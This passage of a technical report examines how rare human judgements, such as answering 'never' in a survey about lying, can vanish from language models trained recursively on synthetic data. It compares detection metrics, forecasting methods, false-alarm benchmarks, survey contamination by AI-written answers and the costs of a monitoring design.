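If a fraction c of the survey answers come from a model that does not produce the answer "never", the measured share of that answer falls from 2 per cent to (1 − c) × 2 per cent. At 8 per cent contamination the share is 1.84 per cent, which hardly matters, but at 83.7 per cent it is 0.33 per cent. If the AI answers come from the model under test, the total variation and Wasserstein distances between that model and the "human" data also shrink by the factor 1 − c. At the higher contamination rate, an evaluator would measure only about a sixth of the true gap and might conclude that the model had kept up with human opinion.

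Contamination by AI answers could lead a single survey to understate a rare reason in its open answers and overstate a rare choice in its multiple-choice questions. In Xu and Malkin's open question on how drone operators should handle personal data, 11.1 per cent of the suspected AI answers asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 29.6 per cent of the others. The suspected answers covered more themes, a median of four compared with one, but resembled one another more closely. Counting themes per answer would therefore make the contaminated sample look richer. In multiple-choice questions, suspected AI users were more willing to let drones film them in private spaces such as bedrooms. They also failed a reading check more often, so Xu and Malkin can't tell whether these choices came from the AI or from participants clicking carelessly.

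Researchers don't always remove AI-written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), and 100 of them had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written responses, and six of the 44 had kept them without any special treatment. Since 38 of the 100 had collected text to train models, some AI-written responses may have entered training data as human writing. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the questionnaire.

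Velutharambath and colleagues consider reliable detection "not yet feasible". Höhne, Claassen and colleagues (2026), in *Survey data contamination through Large Language Models*, are more optimistic. They trained a separate classifier for each of three open questions in a German survey on same-gender partnerships, and the classifiers caught 97 to 100 per cent of the answers written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. But they tested the classifiers on AI answers from the same model and prompts used in training, mixed with an equal number of human answers.

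Real surveys usually contain fewer AI answers. The results for the adoption question imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of human answers. If 80 of 1,000 answers came from Gemini, the filter would remove 79 of them along with about 19 written by people, which is as many people as answer "never" in the lying survey. If the filter misclassified unusual views as AI writing, it could remove most of the judgement the evaluator wants to measure.

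Preventing AI use may work better than filtering out AI answers. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it. They suspected four of the 50 in the basic version, although a difference that small could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but led to many careless answers instead.

Data from before chatbots avoids the problem, but opinions change, so a fall in the model's share of "never" answers might eventually reflect a real change in society. An evaluator needs some new human answers to distinguish such a change from a loss of diversity in the model. These answers are becoming harder to get. *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (University of Michigan Alumni Association, 2026) reports that falling response rates have made polling far more expensive. Some researchers are exploring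 "synthetic respondents" as a substitute, but using them to monitor diversity loss would mean comparing one model with another.

### Forecasting a loss before it happens

All the metrics so far measure a model that already exists. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* describes how to forecast losses six rounds ahead without running complete chains for every setting.

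In each round of the study, the researchers train a new model on 128 examples, some fresh real data and the rest output from the previous model. They mark out a rare region of the data and, inside it, a core of the most typical rare examples. A chain of models fails if, after six rounds, the model gives the core less than half its original share.

The forecast combines probability theory with experiments. If we know how often the current model produces rare examples, we can calculate the chance of each possible number of them in the next training set. To find out how a model responds to that number, the researchers train many separate models for a single generation each, on sets with different numbers of rare examples, and measure their output. From both parts they build a table P, which gives the chance that a training set with i rare examples leads to one with j. In simplified form, the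 risk after six rounds is

R = μ × P⁶ × h,

where μ holds the probabilities of the starting counts and h holds the chance that a model trained on each count fails.

If every model in the lying survey exactly copied the shares in its 100 training answers, with no new human data, P would contain binomial probabilities. The same kind of multiplication would then give a chance of about 58 per cent that "never" had vanished by generation 6. Real models don't copy exactly, so the researchers need the experiments.

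The forecasts were fixed before the chains that tested them were run. The table compares their average error in predicting the risk of failure, in percentage points, with that of a simpler method.

| Test | Error | Error of a simpler method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated counts, 2,178 settings | 0.49 | 1.85 | Bell-curve approximation |
| Nine small generators of two-dimensional data | 2.60 to 5.69 | 9.45 to 23.50 | Ignoring how noise changes the models' response |
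| A tenth generator, standard DDIM | 16.38 | 34.72 | The same |
| Clothing images, bags up to 12.5% of the data | 3.96 | 6.36 | Interpolating between complete chains |
| Clothing images, bags 20% of the data | 3.14 | 10.78 | Assuming that models copy their training proportions |

The method failed on DDIM, a way of sampling from diffusion models, because DDIM's output deteriorated further in every round, which single-generation experiments can't reveal. The researchers then devised a stability check that tracks the core's share of the rare region over several rounds. The check clearly identified DDIM as unstable, but they had chosen its thresholds after seeing the method fail on DDIM. It classified four of five new generators as stable, but only two of those four met every accuracy condition, and the other two missed narrowly. The check also requires the multi-round chains that the method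 was meant to avoid.

The clothing images come from Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures. In the earlier bag experiment, the real data was 80 per cent T-shirts and 20 per cent bags. Each training set contained 72 real images and 56 generated ones, and the researchers added noise to the generated images. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags. But the most typical bags, meaning the half of real bags that the classifier scored highest, had fallen to 57.4 per cent of their reference share. Without the noise, they fell to 81.9 per cent.

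In an average round, the noise raised the proportion of generated images labelled as bags from 21.8 to 24.0 per cent, because the classifier now labelled some T-shirts as bags. But it cut the proportion in the category's core from 6.5 to 2.8 per cent, which an evaluator who counted only bags would have missed. Similarly, a language model might still answer "never" 2 per cent of the time but no longer give the reasons people actually give for that answer.

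The forecast for this case gave a 34.6 per cent chance that the core would end below half its reference share, close to the 35.4 per cent of test chains in which it did. A forecast based on experiments without noise gave only 8.8 per cent, so a developer who changes the filter or the sampling method would have to repeat the experiments.

These results may not apply to language models. The study didn't test any, and bags were ten times as common as "never" is in the survey. The method also works only if the number of rare examples largely determines how the next model behaves. A language model may learn to defend an unusual judgement partly from related passages, so two training sets with the same number of rare examples could produce different models. If each model starts from its predecessor's weights, the chain might drift as DDIM did, because each model also depends on what earlier models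 learned.

The number of training runs is another obstacle. The forecasts for images with rarer bags took 5,694 runs, fewer than the 18,816 behind the interpolation, but a large language model could not be trained that many times. A developer could instead fine-tune small models on sets with 0, 1, 5 or 20 passages defending "never" and measure how often each model gives that answer. Whether large models would follow the same curve is unknown.

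### What does an alarm cost?

Any metric can catch every loss if its threshold is loose enough, so a claim of early warning means little without a false-alarm rate. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) introduces Loopzero, a benchmark that accepts a detector only if it raises an alarm on between 3 and 7 per cent of control cases, in which no collapse follows.

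Mullett tested standard warning signals from research on sudden shifts in complex systems, along with a new detector that combines growing disturbances, increasing persistence and falling diversity. One test used stock-market data from the volatility crisis of February 2018 and the trading halts of March 2020. The other used ratings from the MovieLens-25M data set to simulate a film recommender that repeatedly learned from its own suggestions.

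| Test | Detector | False alarms | Collapses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Autocorrelation (similarity to the previous value) | 5 of 38 | 1 of 16 |
| Markets | Permutation entropy (irregularity of rises and falls) | 14 of 38 | 4 of 16 |
| Markets | Loopzero's own detector | 0 of 38 | 0 of 16 |
| Film recommender | Matrix profile (search for unusual stretches) | 1.4% of 4,755 | 11.1% of 35,584 |
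| Film recommender | Loopzero's own detector | 0 of 4,755 | 0 of 35,584 |

None of the detectors passed the benchmark, including its own. This is weaker evidence against early warning than it sounds. The market test had only 38 controls, so a detector had to raise exactly two false alarms to fall within the band. In the film test, matrix profile failed because it raised too few false alarms, which few users would consider a fault. A finer choice of thresholds might have let it pass.

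The effects were discouragingly small. On the film data, diversity was lower before a collapse, as predicted, but only by 0.17 standard deviations. If the signal followed a bell curve, a detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would catch about 7 per cent of the collapses, barely better than chance. The results also depended on the length of the simulation. When Mullett shortened it from 50 steps to 40, one of the three signals changed in the opposite direction from the prediction, and at 60 steps, two were indistinguishable from zero.

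Mullett left the full test on language models for later work but made a preliminary check using perplexity values read off charts published by Shumailov and colleagues. All three signals moved in the predicted direction. Mullett could not estimate a false-alarm rate from those data because there were only five runs under each regime and every run went through recursive training. The "diversity" signal measured how much the runs differed from one another rather than how varied any model's output was.

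A fixed false-alarm budget can also be used for language models, although the detectors may not transfer. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over ten generations. An evaluator needs about 460 control cases to confirm a 5 per cent rate to within 2 percentage points. The GPT-2 experiment in *Silent Collapse* had one stable chain as a control, and Zhang's entropy rule raised an alarm there too.

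### The metrics side by side

The next table applies the metrics from earlier sections to the survey. In every case, "rarely" gains the share that "never" loses.

| Metric | What it compares | "Never" halved | "Never" lost | Sample needed | Main cause of false or missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall perplexity | Model's probabilities with human answers | +0.44% | +20% at one in a million, infinite at zero | 2,200 human answers for halving | Shifts between popular answers |
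| Perplexity on "never" passages | Model's probabilities with those passages | Doubles | 20,000-fold at one in a million, infinite at zero | About 20 human passages for halving | Changes in style, leaked test passages |
| Diversity index | Outputs with one another | −0.2% | −0.5% | 580,000 outputs for halving, 108,000 for loss | Noise and shifts between popular answers |
| Hill number of order 1 | Shares of categories in the output | −2% | −5% | 21,000 outputs for halving, 2,200 for loss | New categories that hide a lost one |
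| Neighbourhood coverage | Embeddings of outputs and human texts | No change | 100% to 98% | About 1,000 of each for loss | Opposite views with similar embeddings |
| Category coverage | Outputs with a list of human answers | No change | 5/5 to 4/5 | 149 outputs for loss | Mislabelled outputs that keep a lost answer on the list |
| Tail retention | Later share with original share | 50% | 0% | 2,300 outputs for halving, 390 for loss | Changes in the classifier's error rate |
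| Normalised Wasserstein distance | Two opinion distributions | 0.0025 | 0.005 | One query if token probabilities are available | Random shifts in popular answers |

Only tail retention and perplexity on the rare passages respond strongly to a halving, when a warning is most useful. Both require someone to have collected the judgement beforehand. Together, they can also help identify the cause. If the model has stopped writing "never" but predicts human passages defending that answer as well as before, the cause is probably the sampling method or post-training, and a developer may be able to get the answer back by asking for it.

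### How much warning is possible?

Even a perfect measurement of the output may give no warning before an answer disappears. In the replacement chain with 100 training answers, "never" disappears in the first step 13 per cent of the time, before any halving is visible. The risk depends on the number of copies in the training data. If a large training set contains k copies of an answer, and a model that reproduces their share exactly writes an equally large set, the new set contains no copies with a probability of about e^(−k). This probability is 37 per cent for one copy, 5 per cent for three and 0.005 per cent for ten.

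Counting the copies of rare content in the planned training set gives a warning before training begins. Three passages that defend a rare judgement are too few, but ten make it fairly safe from sampling error for one generation. Counting also takes less work than most of the alternatives, although it assumes that the model learns from every copy.

With more copies, monitoring the output works well for catching drift. If 200 of 10,000 training answers are "never", the number typically changes by about 14 from one generation to the next, so chance alone would usually take dozens of generations to halve it. But a top-p filter can remove the answer in a single generation, however many copies there were. No output metric can detect such a loss in advance, so the developer has to be able to reverse it.

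### A monitoring design

A workable design has five parts:

1. **A sealed human test set.** Researchers ask about 1,000 people each moral question, collect their reasons, and ask those with rare answers again to remove careless responses. They store the set where no training crawler can reach it and never publish the passages. Since even a private set can leak, they hold some passages back for later generations.
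2. **Named rare judgements.** The evaluator lists the answers, reasons and exceptions found in the human sample. The list also includes the invented judgements that the recognition test requires.
3. **Repeated sampling at fixed settings.** Every generation gets the same questions in the same wordings, with the same number of outputs. One set of outputs uses the full distribution and another uses the settings that ordinary users get. Comparing the two shows whether a filter caused the loss.
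4. **Thresholds from repeat runs.** The evaluator samples generation 0 many times to learn how much the count of each judgement varies when nothing has changed.
5. **A stored earlier model.** The developer keeps generation 0 and the human data, and deletes no later generation until its successor has passed the tests.

The stored model is also a control for the measurement. If the evaluator runs it alongside each new generation and its count of "never" also changes, the classifier or the sampling software has probably changed. Without this check, a software update could be mistaken for a loss or could hide one.

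If generation 0 answers "never" exactly 2 per cent of the time, a batch of 2,300 outputs contains 46 such answers on average. An alarm set at 34 or fewer goes off by chance in about 4 per cent of batches, which is within Loopzero's band, and catches a true halving about 99 per cent of the time. With 500 questions, it would still produce about 20 false alarms per generation. Repeating the test on new outputs for the flagged questions reduces this to about one, while a true halving still has a 98 per cent chance of setting off the alarm both times. These figures assume independent outputs, and the repeat runs show whether the real counts vary more.

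However, repeated sampling of one model doesn't show how much models trained only on human data differ from one another. Changing the random seed alone could move the share of "never" from 2 to 1.5 per cent. To account for this variation, a developer would need to train several control models without synthetic data, and may be able to afford that only for small models.

An evaluator can check that the alarm works by using a version of the deletion test suggested for coverage. The evaluator changes half or all of the "never" answers in a batch from generation 0 to "rarely", then runs the batch through the whole procedure to see whether the alarm goes off. Loopzero's detector had no false alarms because it never went off, and a test like this would have exposed the problem early.

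After a confirmed alarm, the developer first checks whether the model still produces the judgement on request. If it doesn't, the developer can look for it in the stored model or the human archive, and finally in new interviews. An outside evaluator can count answers from any service that accepts queries, but only a developer can count copies in the training data or keep a withdrawn model available.

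### Comparison with the published rules

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* recommends broader monitoring that needs fewer resources, in which developers track rare cases, diversity scores and how quickly more data improves the model, in each round and as short moving averages. Each metric has green, amber and red thresholds. When a metric reaches red, the developer lowers the synthetic share, samples more diversely, adds human data and finally returns to the last stable model. The review also advises developers to keep a core of human data that they "never delete" and to record how they produced every synthetic text.

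The archive and the records fit the design above well, but the moving averages don't because they delay the alarm. If tail retention drops from 100 per cent to zero in one round, a three-round average is still 67 per cent in that round. The review also doesn't specify who should list the rare cases or how many samples they require. It describes the overhead as low, which is true of measuring entropy but not of counting an answer that occurs 2 per cent of the time.

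It also sets no limit on false alarms. If amber meant two standard errors and the three metrics varied independently, a healthy chain would have about a 75 per cent chance of at least one amber signal in ten rounds. The metrics can also fail to detect a real loss. A developer who returns to the "last stable" model relies on them to identify it, so if they missed the disappearance of "never", that model may lack "never" too.

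The review suggests different limits on synthetic data for different tasks: 60 to 90 per cent for creative work, 30 to 50 per cent for models that follow instructions, and at most 10 per cent for medical, legal or financial reasoning. It does not base these figures on an experiment, and it gives no limit for moral or political content. A chatbot's answers about lying would presumably fall in the middle group. At that group's upper limit, half the data would be synthetic, so if the current model had stopped answering "never", the share of that answer could halve in one generation.

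### Monitoring or fresh human answers?

The human baseline accounts for most of the cost of monitoring. Xu and Malkin paid participants $15 an hour. At that rate, if giving an answer and a reason takes two minutes, 1,000 answers cost $500. Collecting that many for each of 500 questions costs $250,000, before platform fees, repeat interviews and the work of sorting reasons. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, sampling 2,300 model answers of 200 tokens to each question costs $2,300 per generation. Classifying those answers with another model might cost about the same.

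A developer could skip the monitoring and collect a new set of human answers for every generation. This would cost another $250,000 each time, but the developer could train directly on the new answers, which would include judgements missing from the original list. With monitoring, the developer pays for new answers only to the questions that trigger an alarm. If ten questions fail both tests, replacing their human data costs $5,000.

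Monitoring alone does not restore lost content. In Zhang's experiments, a constant supply of real data protected perplexity at least as well as adjusting the data mixture in response to a warning signal. But general human data is an inefficient way to restore one rare answer, because even among responses to the relevant question, only about 2 per cent would contain it.

A sensible compromise is to pay for a good baseline once, monitor every generation, and ask new people a rotating tenth of the questions each time. That adds about $25,000 per generation. It would show whether people's views had changed, which a sealed archive can't, as long as the researchers can make sure that people wrote the answers.
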